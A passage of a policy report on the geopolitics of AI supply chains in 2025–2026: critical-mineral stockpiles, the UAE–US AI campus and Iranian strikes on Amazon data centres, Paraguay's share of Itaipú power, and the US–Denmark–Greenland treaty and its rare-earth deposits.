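On 4 February 2026 the United States hosted ministers from more than 50 countries in Washington to discuss critical minerals. Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading group that would keep prices above an agreed floor, so that cheap Chinese metal could not bankrupt new producers the way low prices had bankrupted Molycorp. Two days earlier Trump had launched Project Vault, a stockpile for American manufacturers. The US Export-Import Bank is lending it $10 billion, according to Mongabay's *Scrutiny grows over DRC-US minerals deal* (2026), and private investors bring the total to about $12 billion. General Motors, Boeing and Google were among the first companies to join.

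At 5% interest, holding $12 billion of metal costs $600 million a year before storage. The IEA's estimate for all countries outside the dominant supplier is of the same order, at under $900 million a year. But a stockpile can cover a shortage only temporarily, and the 2026 outlook explains why it may run out before new plants open.

One reason is that refineries cost more to build and run outside China. Suppose a Chinese plant that makes 5,000 tonnes of oxide a year costs $250 million to build. At a 10% cost of capital, that adds $5 to the cost of each kilogram. If running costs are $20 a kilogram, the plant breaks even at $25. A foreign plant that costs twice as much to build and 50% more to run, in line with the IEA's estimates, breaks even at $40. At a market price of $30, the Chinese plant makes money and the foreign one loses $50 million a year.

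A government can cover the gap with a contract for difference, which pays the producer the difference when the market price is below an agreed level. Here that would cost $50 million a year, and more if China lowered its price. The IEA describes such costs as an insurance premium, and manufacturers could pass most of them on to their customers.

The IEA estimates that magnet supply chains alone need about $60 billion over ten years. Governments in advanced economies committed around $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but they have paid out much less. Company investment fell by 9% the same year, and spending on exploration fell by more than 10%. Costs have also risen. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 cut supplies of sulphur, which refineries need for acid, and China then curbed its exports of sulphuric acid.

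Suppliers can also use their position against buyers, as Congo did with cobalt. Its export restrictions helped push the price up by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026. Under the December agreement, Congo must notify Washington of changes to its cobalt quota, but it can still make them.

### Does AI demand drive the pressure abroad?

In their February 2026 article, Lipstein and Kneese argue that American pressure on Venezuela and Greenland is part of the same supply chain as the data centres that American towns are fighting, and call the result a "new wave of resource imperialism". US officials make the connection themselves, and Pax Silica is the best example. Batteries also support the article's argument, since data centres compete with cars and grids for lithium.

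Chatham House's *If Trump wants 2026 to be a year of critical minerals collaboration* (2026) lists data centres as a source of mineral demand alongside the energy transition and the growth of poorer countries. It estimates that giving Africa energy infrastructure comparable to Europe's would take about a billion tonnes of copper, nearly 2,000 times what data centres would use in 2030. Arms production also adds to demand, because fighter jets need heavy rare earths. Chatham House also considers it a fallacy to equate control of territory with supply.

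Small tonnages do not fully refute the critics, because a government can act on a belief about AI that the market figures do not support. A better test is whether Washington would have sought these agreements without AI. It almost certainly would have in Ukraine, since Trump wanted a return on military aid and the agreement covers oil and gas. It probably would have in Congo, given how much of the country's copper and cobalt goes to China. AI played an indirect part there, because American chip controls helped provoke the Chinese mineral controls that made Washington anxious about supply. Pax Silica and its zones are hard to imagine without AI.

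The clearest case of coercion was in March 2025, when the United States suspended arms deliveries to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it before the two countries had signed their minerals agreement. Trump and Zelensky had argued at the White House days earlier over how to end the war. The aid resumed after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal, seven weeks before it signed the minerals agreement.

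## Cheap power abroad: the Gulf, the Itaipú dam and the war with Iran, 2025–2026

American technology companies that cannot get a grid connection at home have a reason to look abroad for governments that can supply large amounts of power. The largest plan of this kind was for Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where summer afternoons regularly pass 40°C. Less than ten months after the American and Emirati governments announced the plan, Iranian drones hit data centres in the UAE.

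### Why build in a desert

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. They planned 5 GW of capacity on 10 square miles (26 km²), powered by nuclear, solar and gas, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus. It is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and Sheikh Mohamed's brother. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

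At full load the whole campus would use about 44 TWh a year, slightly more than the UAE's four nuclear reactors produce. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the campus could use electricity equivalent to a quarter of the country's current demand.

The heat adds little to the cost of a campus. If the climate raises PUE by 0.2, the extra power costs about $79 million a year per gigawatt of computers at $50 per MWh, which is under 0.2% of the price of a $50 billion campus. The timing is a bigger problem, because the extra cooling load comes on the same afternoons when air conditioning pushes the whole grid to its peak.

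Abu Dhabi agreed to buy power from its 2 GW Al Dhafra solar farm at about $13 per MWh, but the panels produce nothing at night. The state-owned company Masdar is building a project with 5.2 GW of panels and large batteries to deliver a constant 1 GW, at a cost of about $6 billion. Spread over 25 years at a cost of capital between 7% and 10%, that comes to an ordinary electricity price of $59–75 per MWh before maintenance.

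An efficient gas plant burns about 6.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each MWh it generates. At $3 per million Btu, the fuel costs about $20 per MWh. At $10, a price Europe has often paid since 2021, it costs about $65. A government that owns the gas can charge its own power plants the lower price, but it gives up export income when it does.

Money and speed probably mattered at least as much as the price of power. The Emirati state controls the land and the utilities, and the ruling family controls the developer, so the project needs the consent of very few people. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists abundant funding and a strategic location alongside cheap energy as the region's attractions. The Commerce Department advertised that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE.

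### Chips on conditions

The campus needs American chips, which gave Washington a say in how it would run. In return for access to them, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It also promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House (2025). The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which must check their customers' identities.

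Sources told Reuters in 2025 that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year (KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). If each chip and its share of the server draws 2 kW, those imports would add a gigawatt of demand each year and fill the campus in about five years. The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At 2 kW each, G42's chips would draw up to 70 MW.

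Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) discusses publishing those requirements as part of a clear roadmap for Gulf exports. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. Some hit buildings of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, which had opened in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022. These sites provided ordinary cloud services to banks and shops and were not part of the new campus.

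| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE, and another lands near one in Bahrain and damages it | Amazon |
| 23 March | Drone activity disrupts AWS in Bahrain again | Amazon |
| 21 July | Cruise missiles "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain | Iran's Revolutionary Guard only |
| 15 September | AWS cannot restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones | Amazon |

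AWS described damage to the buildings and their power supply, and water damage from firefighting. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company's warning that recovery would be "prolonged". Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

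The outage was so wide because the March strikes took out two of the UAE's three AWS availability zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Availability zones are groups of buildings kept separate so that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others, and the standard advice is to keep copies in more than one zone. Even customers who had followed this advice lost service, though those with backups in another part of the world could recover.

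By September the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in both countries. It has not confirmed the Guard's July claim, and Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, reported that Bahraini and American officials had not responded to it.

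Deliberate targeting is the most likely explanation for the strikes on the data centres, even allowing for Iran's interest in presenting a lucky hit as a plan. Direct hits on two separate sites in two days are hard to attribute to stray drones. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was targeted for its supposed support of enemy military and intelligence work, though the drone there landed near the building and the direct hits were in the UAE. AWS declined to comment. The Revolutionary Guard has also claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military. Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the Guard later announced another strike on Amazon in Bahrain as retaliation for assassinations.

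The accusation had some basis. Kahn reports that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's AI model Claude. Nobody outside the military knows whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

This does not mean that data centres caused the fighting. Iran also attacked air bases, oil facilities and, reportedly, the port of Jebel Ali in Dubai, and it would have had the same reasons to fire at countries hosting American troops if they had no data centres. AI infrastructure mattered mainly as a target once the war had begun. Iran later named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Oracle and G42, as "legitimate targets", according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. In April its armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of a site that had not been public. The site lies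 near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and which Iran had already targeted.

### A campus in pieces

Emirati officials began reviewing the plan soon after the first attacks. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising it, and four of them said the single 5 GW campus would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive, such as those with military data, inside mountains in the north. The redesign includes electronic jamming and interceptors for drones and missiles, and will probably add blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the project's details.

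A data centre's cooling equipment needs protection because it sits outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out in March that an attacker can stop a data centre by destroying enough of its chillers, without touching the server halls. If the computers are spread over five sites, one successful raid stops only a fifth of them. But each site then needs its own grid connection and air defence, and companies that train a single model on very large numbers of chips prefer to keep them close together. Companies that use the chips to answer customers' questions lose much less by splitting them up.

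The effect on insurance is harder to see, because premiums are private. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover or carry the risk themselves. Power that is $50 per MWh cheaper saves a 1 GW campus about 0.8% of its cost each year. A yearly war premium of about 0.8% of the campus's cost, or a 0.8% yearly chance of losing the site, would cancel that saving. Amazon's two Gulf regions had operated for a combined total of about ten years when the war shut one down and crippled the other. That is far too little experience to estimate a rate, but it gives little reason to think the yearly risk is below 1%.

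Investors have not left, though, which fits the idea that they came for more than cheap electricity. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that state-backed projects in both countries were going ahead, and that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion towards more than 6 GW of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia. In the UAE, the G42 company Khazna has finished the two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW and is now commissioning them (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Nagraj (2026) reported the same milestone on 8 December in *UAE–US AI Campus*. The 200 MW is 4% of the planned total, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* had promised 500 MW in 2026.

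The Gulf's location is a weaker selling point than it was. A data center there that is meant to serve customers in Europe, Asia and Africa needs the Red Sea's submarine cables as much as it needs power. Seventeen cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between the three continents, and Yemen's Houthi movement renewed its threats there during the war.

### Licence-free chips for a wartime ally

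On 10 July 2026 the United States loosened its export controls for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, receive AI chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country, including state-owned corporations, still needs one.

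The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027. BIS wrote that the two must become American companies by then or apply again, even though the UAE's national security adviser controls the business. The UAE keeps its land and power plants, but BIS decides who may fill the buildings and can let the permission lapse. This brings what began as an access deal close to giving the United States a right of control.

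BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents it as a reward for military help. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links it to the UAE's growing part in Washington's Iran strategy. The war can explain only part of the change, because the two governments had agreed on chips nine months before the first airstrike. Washington also relaxed its rules on military equipment and satellites in the same document, so AI chips were one of several things it could offer an ally, though probably the one Abu Dhabi wanted most. The campus gave both governments something to trade, and the UAE offered investment and distance from China in return for chips.

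### What the closure of Hormuz did to metals

Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, by early March. The closure mainly affected oil and gas, but the IEA also names aluminium, sulphur and helium as badly affected. The Middle East makes around 8% of the world's aluminium, and several smelters there cut production. The region supplies about a quarter of the world's sulphur, and half of all sulphur shipped by sea passes through the strait.

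Sulphur from Gulf oil and gas reaches metal refineries as sulphuric acid. The oil and gas contain hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous and corrosive gas that processing plants have to remove. The plants turn it into solid sulphur, which they sell abroad. An acid plant then burns the sulphur, combines the fumes with more oxygen over a catalyst, and absorbs the product in water to make the acid. One tonne of sulphur gives about three tonnes of acid.

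At many copper mines, operators trickle sulphuric acid through heaps of crushed ore. The acid dissolves the copper, solvent extraction concentrates it, and an electric current deposits the pure metal on steel or copper sheets. Indonesian plants that make nickel for batteries use far more acid. They heat low-grade ore with it under pressure, which takes roughly 10 tonnes of sulphur for each tonne of nickel. If sulphur rose from $200 to $500 a tonne, a tonne of nickel would cost $3,000 more to make, around a fifth of its usual selling price.

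The shock spread beyond the Gulf's own customers after China curbed its acid exports in May, because buyers who had never used Gulf sulphur also had to compete for acid. The IEA reports that acid overtook energy as the largest cost in producing some critical minerals. Higher acid prices should have helped the struggling smelters outside China that now depend on income from by-products, since copper and zinc smelters capture sulphur from their own ore and sell it as acid.

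Helium affects chipmaking more directly. Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply as a by-product of liquefied natural gas. Chip factories blow helium behind silicon wafers to carry heat away during etching, and few gases do this as well. Helium is also hard to stockpile, because the liquid slowly boils off and a delayed container loses its cargo within weeks. Chipmakers can recycle some of it and outbid less urgent buyers such as balloon sellers, so a shortage of moderate length would be more likely to raise their costs than to stop production.

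Competition over AI caused none of this. Data centres account for a small part of the demand for copper and nickel, and Iran's target was the oil trade. But an AI company that had built nothing in the Gulf still depended on the Strait of Hormuz through its suppliers.

### Itaipú's unused half

Itaipú is a 14 GW hydroelectric dam on the Paraná river, which forms part of the border between Brazil and Paraguay. The dam grew out of a dispute between the two countries over land around the Guaíra Falls, where Brazilian soldiers occupied part of the area in 1965. A year later the two governments agreed to share the river's power equally, and the reservoir eventually flooded the falls.

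The 1973 Itaipú treaty gives Brazil and Paraguay half of the dam's electricity each and the right to buy whatever the other does not use. Brazil reads this as ruling out sales to anyone else. Paraguay has always used much less than its half, so Brazil buys the rest and pays compensation on top of the dam's tariff. A 2009 agreement tripled that compensation, which Paraguayans had long considered far too low.

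The financial rules of the Itaipú treaty, Annex C, became open to revision in 2023, after fifty years. The dam had just paid off its construction debt, which had made up most of its costs. Brazil, the main buyer, wanted the tariff to fall accordingly, but Paraguay wanted it to stay high because the surplus pays for public spending. In 2024 they settled on $19.28 a month per kilowatt of capacity for 2024 to 2026. A buyer that used every contracted kilowatt around the clock would pay about $26 per MWh.

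Talks on the permanent rules stopped in the spring of 2025, after Brazilian media reported that Brazil's intelligence agency had hacked Paraguayan officials to learn their position on the tariff. Brazil's government blamed its predecessor. Late that year, the two countries agreed to resume talks, with a deadline of December 2026, when the 2024 price deal ends.

AI became part of the dispute in May 2025, when the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told a Senate committee that Paraguay's surplus power could run AI data centres. In 2024, a dry year, the dam generated about 67 TWh. Paraguay used roughly 20 TWh of its half, which was about 33 TWh, and the remaining 13 TWh would have run a 1.5 GW campus all year. But the surplus is shrinking, and if Paraguay's use of the dam's power grew by 7% a year, it would need its whole half in seven or eight years, well within the life of a data centre.

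Paraguay could host such a campus without Brazil's consent, because the treaty lets each country use its own share of the power at home, but it would need new transmission lines and American chips. If the operator paid $10 per MWh more than Paraguay earns by leaving the power to Brazil, Paraguay would earn an extra $130 million a year on 13 TWh. Brazil would have to replace electricity that it now gets cheaply.

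The prospect of AI data centers therefore gives Paraguay, the weaker partner in the dam, a better alternative in its decades-old dispute with Brazil over the price of power. This helps Paraguay even if nobody builds a data center, as long as Brazil thinks somebody might. Neither government is asking for land, and the United States, whose companies would be the likely customers, has no legal claim on the dam.

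## The dispute over Greenland, 2019–2026

The United States asked Denmark for Greenland, though it never asked Paraguay or the UAE for land. Greenland is an autonomous Danish territory with about 57,000 inhabitants and two very large rare earth deposits, and it lies under the shortest missile routes between Russia and North America. President Trump proposed buying the island in 2019 and threatened to take it by force in January 2026. In September 2026 he settled for a treaty that leaves Greenland in the Danish kingdom and gives the United States more bases and a veto over some foreign investors.

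### From a purchase offer to a treaty

The Truman administration offered Denmark $100 million in gold for Greenland in 1946, for military reasons. Denmark declined, and in 1951 the two countries signed the defence treaty that has governed American bases there ever since. During the Cold War the United States had 17 military installations and more than 10,000 personnel on the island. It now has around 150 personnel at one base, Pituffik Space Base in the north-west, according to *The new US–Denmark–Greenland agreement*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Delivorias, 2026).

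In August 2019 Trump suggested buying Greenland. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the idea absurd, and Trump cancelled a visit to Copenhagen. He revived the idea after winning the 2024 election. His officials considered buying the island, paying its people to join the United States, and offering a Compact of Free Association, the arrangement under which Washington defends and subsidises several Pacific island states. They discussed payments of $10,000 to $100,000 for each Greenlander. The top rate would total about $5.7 billion, roughly a ninth of the price of a 1 GW AI campus.

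In early January 2026 Trump would not rule out using military force to take Greenland. Denmark and several allies sent soldiers there, officially to plan an exercise. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Stands Out in the US-Greenland-Denmark Agreement* (2026), the Arctic specialist Rebecca Pincus says they came to prepare for a possible American invasion. Germany sent 13 people, and most of the other contingents were also tiny. They could not have stopped an attack, but an attacker would have had to fire on soldiers from several NATO countries.

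Trump responded by threatening tariffs on eight European countries. He withdrew the threats on 21 January after talks in Davos with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and announced "the framework of a future deal", according to The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026). He also said he did not intend to use force. Denmark replied that NATO could not negotiate on its behalf and that sovereignty was a "clear red line", according to The Journal's *Vague details emerge of Trump's Greenland 'deal'*.

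The talks then moved to the 1951 treaty, which was much easier to discuss. Washington wanted to remove every limit on its military presence, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026). A 2004 amendment required Washington to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before any significant change. A source told the news agency AFP that nobody had discussed putting the bases under American sovereignty (Arab News' *US, Denmark to renegotiate 1951 Greenland defense pact* (2026)).

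Trump, Frederiksen and Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, signed the security deal in New York on 22 September. Greenland's parliament approved it without opposition on 3 November, and the Danish parliament approved it by 109 votes to none on 19 November. According to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026), the last step is a diplomatic note to Washington.

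### New bases on Danish territory

The signed agreement between the Kingdom of Denmark, Greenland and the United States reaffirms Danish sovereignty in its preamble and recognises Greenlanders as a people with the right to self-determination. Article IV lets the United States expand Pituffik and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east.

One of the parties submits a proposal for any further base, giving the base's location, size and activities. The three governments consult at once in an existing joint committee "to decide implementation details based on mutual agreement". If they have not agreed after 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. Article IV does not provide for a deadlock among the ministers.

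American and Danish officials can therefore read the article differently. A senior US official told Fox News that Denmark and Greenland would be consulted about new installations but could not refuse them. The commentator Arnaud Bertrand agrees in a critical analysis reprinted in *Terms of the Greenland Deal* (Hinderaker, 2026), pointing out that the United States "may establish" more areas and that only the details need consent.

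He is probably right about the principle. The 1951 treaty allowed only areas that both governments agreed were necessary. But a government can delay construction for months at least by withholding agreement on details such as a base's location and size. How much that protects Denmark depends on whether an American president would build without waiting for agreement.

Trump announced the deal as "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland". The claim of permanence is accurate, because the new treaty has no end date and the parties can change it only by mutual consent, whereas the 1951 treaty was to last as long as NATO did. If Greenland becomes independent, it must take over Denmark's obligations. The claim about "all other needs" has no basis in the text, since Greenland still runs its own schools, fisheries and mines.

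The treaty may change little in practice for some years. Pincus doubts that the American presence will grow much soon, because the Pentagon's 2027 budget request does not contain the word "Arctic".

Runways are scarce in Greenland, and both sites already have one, which is a simpler explanation for their selection than interest in resources. American forces built the runway at Narsarsuaq during the Second World War, and the one at Mestersvig served a lead and zinc mine in the 1950s. Both sites are also near resources. Narsarsuaq is within about 50 km of both big rare earth deposits, and Mestersvig is just north of Jameson Land, where an American company is looking for oil.

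### Who may invest in a mine

The treaty's economic provision restricts foreign investment in "Particularly Sensitive Sectors or Activities". Article III lists critical infrastructure and resource extraction as examples and leaves the list open. In these sectors, states and investors from outside NATO, its partner countries and the EU may not have control, significant influence, or access to non-public information that could threaten national security or public order.

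The three governments can make an exception if the investment poses no such threat and all of them agree. *Investeringsscreeningslov på dagsordenen i november* (Jørgensen, 2026), an article in the Greenlandic newspaper Sermitsiaq, reports that "current or future" screening laws are to put the rule into effect.

Trump had said that no American adversary could make sensitive investments in Greenland without "our express written approval". This is nearly true for Chinese and Russian companies, because any exception needs American consent. He did not mention that Denmark and Greenland each have the same veto, or that the article also covers India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which are not American adversaries but are outside the permitted group.

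| | Trump's description | The treaty | Greenland's screening bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors covered | American adversaries | Those from outside NATO, its partners and the EU | All foreign investors |
| Sectors | "Sensitive" investments | Resource extraction, critical infrastructure and others not yet listed | Minerals, hydropower, critical infrastructure and technology, defence, government-owned companies and others |
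| Who can approve | United States | United States, Denmark and Greenland, all three | Greenland's government |
| Stage reached | Announced 18 September 2026 | Approved by both parliaments | First reading on the agenda for 10 November 2026, adoption expected in spring 2027 |

Greenland's bill to screen foreign investment predates the treaty. Greenland had no such law when its government consulted the public on a draft in the autumn of 2025, and the government then postponed the bill for a year, according to ArcticToday's *Greenland delays law to vet foreign investment in strategic sectors*. Investors in particularly sensitive sectors would need authorisation before completing a deal, and the rules would cover some business permits as well as share purchases (Mondaq's *Greenland proposes rules on screening of foreign direct investments*). The government could block a deal or attach conditions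 (Teige, 2026, *Who Can Buy Into Greenland?*).

Under its own bill, Greenland could refuse an American mining company. The treaty leaves that power in place but gives Washington a control right, because Greenland is no longer free to accept a Chinese company.

Article III does not define "NATO partner", which could cause trouble. Bertrand counts the Gulf states among the excluded countries, but NATO has had a formal partnership with Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE since the 2000s. If NATO's own list applies, an Emirati fund could buy into a Greenlandic mine or data centre, but a Saudi fund could not.

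The second gap concerns existing shareholders. The treaty bars outsiders from having influence, not just from acquiring it. Shenghe Resources, a Chinese rare earth company, bought 12.5% of the owner of the Kvanefjeld deposit in 2016, and new share issues have since diluted its stake to under 10%. Denmark's screening law applies to stakes of 10% or more in sensitive sectors, and Greenland's bill sets a higher threshold, so Shenghe could probably keep its stake unless the three governments read "significant influence" broadly.

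The treaty also puts into law what Denmark and the United States had been doing informally to limit Chinese involvement in Greenland. In 2016 the Danish government kept a Chinese company from buying a disused naval base in southern Greenland. After a Chinese state company was shortlisted in 2018 to build airports, Denmark offered to finance them itself, partly because the Pentagon was worried. Biden administration officials urged the owner of Tanbreez, the other big deposit, not to sell to a buyer linked to China. He sold instead to Critical Metals, a New York-listed company, for $5 million in cash and $211 million in shares.

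### Three rare earth deposits

Descriptions of Greenland's mineral wealth tend to mix reserves, the ore that a company could mine at a profit with present methods and prices, with resources, which are what geologists think is in the rock. Delivorias puts the country's rare earth reserves at 1.5 million tonnes, the eighth largest in the world, but reports that the resource at Tanbreez alone may be 28.2 million tonnes.

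The larger figure comes from multiplying about 4.7 billion tonnes of rock by an average rare earth oxide content of 0.6%. By early 2025, detailed drilling had confirmed only about 45 million tonnes of ore with just under 0.4% oxide. That ore contains about 170,000 tonnes of oxide, which is well under 1% of the headline amount but enough to keep a mine going for decades.

The dates in the last column below are rough estimates, and they assume that financing holds up.

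| Deposit | Rare earth oxide in the ore | Estimated contents | Main obstacle | Earliest plausible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanbreez | about 0.4% where drilled | 28.2 million tonnes | Nobody refines this kind of ore commercially | Concentrate around 2029 or 2030 |
| Kvanefjeld | about 1.1% | over 11 million tonnes | Uranium law and a lawsuit | None while the law stands |
| Sarfartoq | about 1.7% | under 0.2 million tonnes | Still at the exploration stage | Mid-2030s |

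The ore at Mountain Pass in California contains roughly 6% or 7% rare earth oxide. Before any losses, producing a tonne of oxide takes about 15 tonnes of ore there and 250 tonnes at Tanbreez in Greenland. A low grade does not by itself rule out mining. The clays of southern China and Myanmar are poorer still, but a salt solution washes the metals out of them. At Tanbreez the metals are locked inside a hard mineral called eudialyte.

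Magnets can separate much of the eudialyte from the surrounding rock, which gives a concentrate fit for shipping. At the refinery, acid dissolves eudialyte easily, but it also dissolves the silica in it, which then sets into a gel that traps the metals and clogs the filters. Chemists can avoid the gel in the laboratory by using very little water at first, but nobody has yet done this profitably on an industrial scale.

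Tanbreez has two advantages over Kvanefjeld. More than 27% of its rare earths are the heavy ones that China controls most tightly, compared with about 3% at Kvanefjeld, although much of Tanbreez's heavy share is yttrium. Its ore also contains very little uranium, so the law that stopped Kvanefjeld does not apply to it. Greenland granted a mining licence in 2020 and approved the mining plan in October 2026.

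Critical Metals put the cost of the first stage at $290 million. In June 2025 the US Export-Import Bank sent it a non-binding letter of interest for a $120 million loan. The company was then aiming for first production in 2026.

If the mine dug 500,000 tonnes of ore a year and lost none of the metal, it would produce 2,000 tonnes of oxide, about 0.5% of world output. At $100 a kilogram, a generous average that assumes Chinese controls keep prices high, the oxide would be worth $200 million a year. The mine would earn less than that, because it would sell concentrate and the refinery would take its share.

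Greenland has no refinery, and the IEA already expects mines outside China to outgrow the plants that could process their output. Ucore, which plans a separation plant in Louisiana, signed a letter of intent for up to 10,000 tonnes of Tanbreez concentrate a year, about an eighth of the mine's planned output.

A mining company in Greenland must bring in its supplies by sea and build its own harbour, power station and housing, because no roads connect the towns and there is no national grid. Delivorias notes that the climate stops mining in most of Greenland for much of the year and that nobody has mined rare earths there so far. Climate and access are less of a problem at Tanbreez and Kvanefjeld than at most sites, since both are near fjords in the far south.

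Sarfartoq, near Kangerlussuaq on the west coast, is a small deposit with an unusually large share of neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals. It is also the only deposit whose buyer had a refinery. Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company with a separation plant in Estonia, agreed in 2022 to acquire the exploration licence and send the ore there. The last published economic study of the site is from 2011, when prices were near their peak, so it is a poor guide to current costs.

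### Uranium and the $11.6 billion claim

Kvanefjeld is the best-studied ore deposit in Greenland and the most politically contested. It lies a few kilometres from the town of Narsaq and contains about 270,000 tonnes of uranium, at a concentration of roughly 270 parts per million. Residents feared that radioactive dust and tailings would contaminate some of the country's few sheep farms. The Inuit Ataqatigiit party campaigned against the mine, won the 2021 election and passed a law banning exploration and mining of deposits with more than 100 parts per million of uranium.

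The owner, an Australian company now called Energy Transition Minerals, had spent more than a decade on the project, with the encouragement of earlier governments. It argues that its exploration licence entitled it to a mining licence and that the later law cannot cancel this right. If it cannot mine, it is claiming $11.6 billion, more than three times the roughly $3.5 billion that Greenland's economy produces in a year.

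The amount is an estimate of the profits the company might have made, and courts seldom award close to that much for an unbuilt mine. A government with such a small budget still has to take the claim seriously. The company would almost certainly prefer the mine to the money, so the claim also puts pressure on the government to repeal the law.

Greenland has continued to set limits since the treaty. In October 2026 Trump announced that oil, gas and mineral exploration would begin there. Danish officials replied that Greenland's laws and permits still applied, Trapnell reports. On 16 October Greenland's parliament voted unanimously to ban deep-sea mineral extraction until the end of 2029, and the ban can be extended two years at a time (European Interest's *Greenland's Parliament bans deep-sea mineral extraction* (2026)). The vote had little immediate effect because nobody was about to mine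 the seabed, but it showed that parliament would set its mining policy independently of Trump's announcements.

### An AI campus at Kangerlussuaq

The most direct link between Greenland and AI is a plan for a data centre at Kangerlussuaq, a settlement of about 500 people. Drew Horn, a former Trump administration official, and the Greenlandic businessman Svend Hardenberg joined forces on it in February 2026. They called it one of the world's largest AI data-centre projects and expected it to eventually need gigawatts of power.

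Kangerlussuaq resembles the places that attracted the first Nordic data centres in having flat land, dry cold air and a town in need of work, but it lacks the big power stations that Luleå and Rjukan had nearby. American forces built its airfield in the Second World War, and it was Greenland's main international airport until Nuuk opened a longer runway in 2024 and took most of the traffic.

Greenland's five hydropower plants have a combined capacity of about 90 MW, and no line connects any of them to Kangerlussuaq. A 1 GW campus would need about eleven times that capacity. The region has undeveloped hydropower, which the American company Alcoa studied from 2007 for an aluminium smelter it never built. The smelter would have made around 350,000 tonnes a year, which takes about 5 TWh of electricity, a little under three-fifths of what a 1 GW campus uses in a year at full load.

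The alternative is imported fuel. With liquefied gas at $10 per million Btu, fuel for a 1 GW campus at 90% load would cost about $510 million a year. A campus in the United States that buys gas at $3 would pay about $150 million. The extra $360 million is three times the most a cold climate could save. The inner fjord also freezes in winter, so the operator would have to store several months' supply.

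Data connections would be a smaller problem. Submarine cables link Nuuk and the south to Canada and Iceland, and a branch runs up the west coast to Sisimiut, about 130 km from Kangerlussuaq. Training an AI model requires a reliable link, though not a fast one to customers, and sea ice can delay the repair of a broken cable for months.

The plan seems to have made little progress since February. In December the oil executive Robert Price was still telling Trapnell that Greenland needed energy before it could build data centres. He is right, though he has an interest in energy coming first. A developer who could raise money for a gigawatt of AI chips would find almost any site with a working grid connection safer. The plan may still be useful to its promoters as an option on land and hydropower rights, and it gives Greenland's government a reason to have the rivers surveyed again.

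### What Greenlanders wanted

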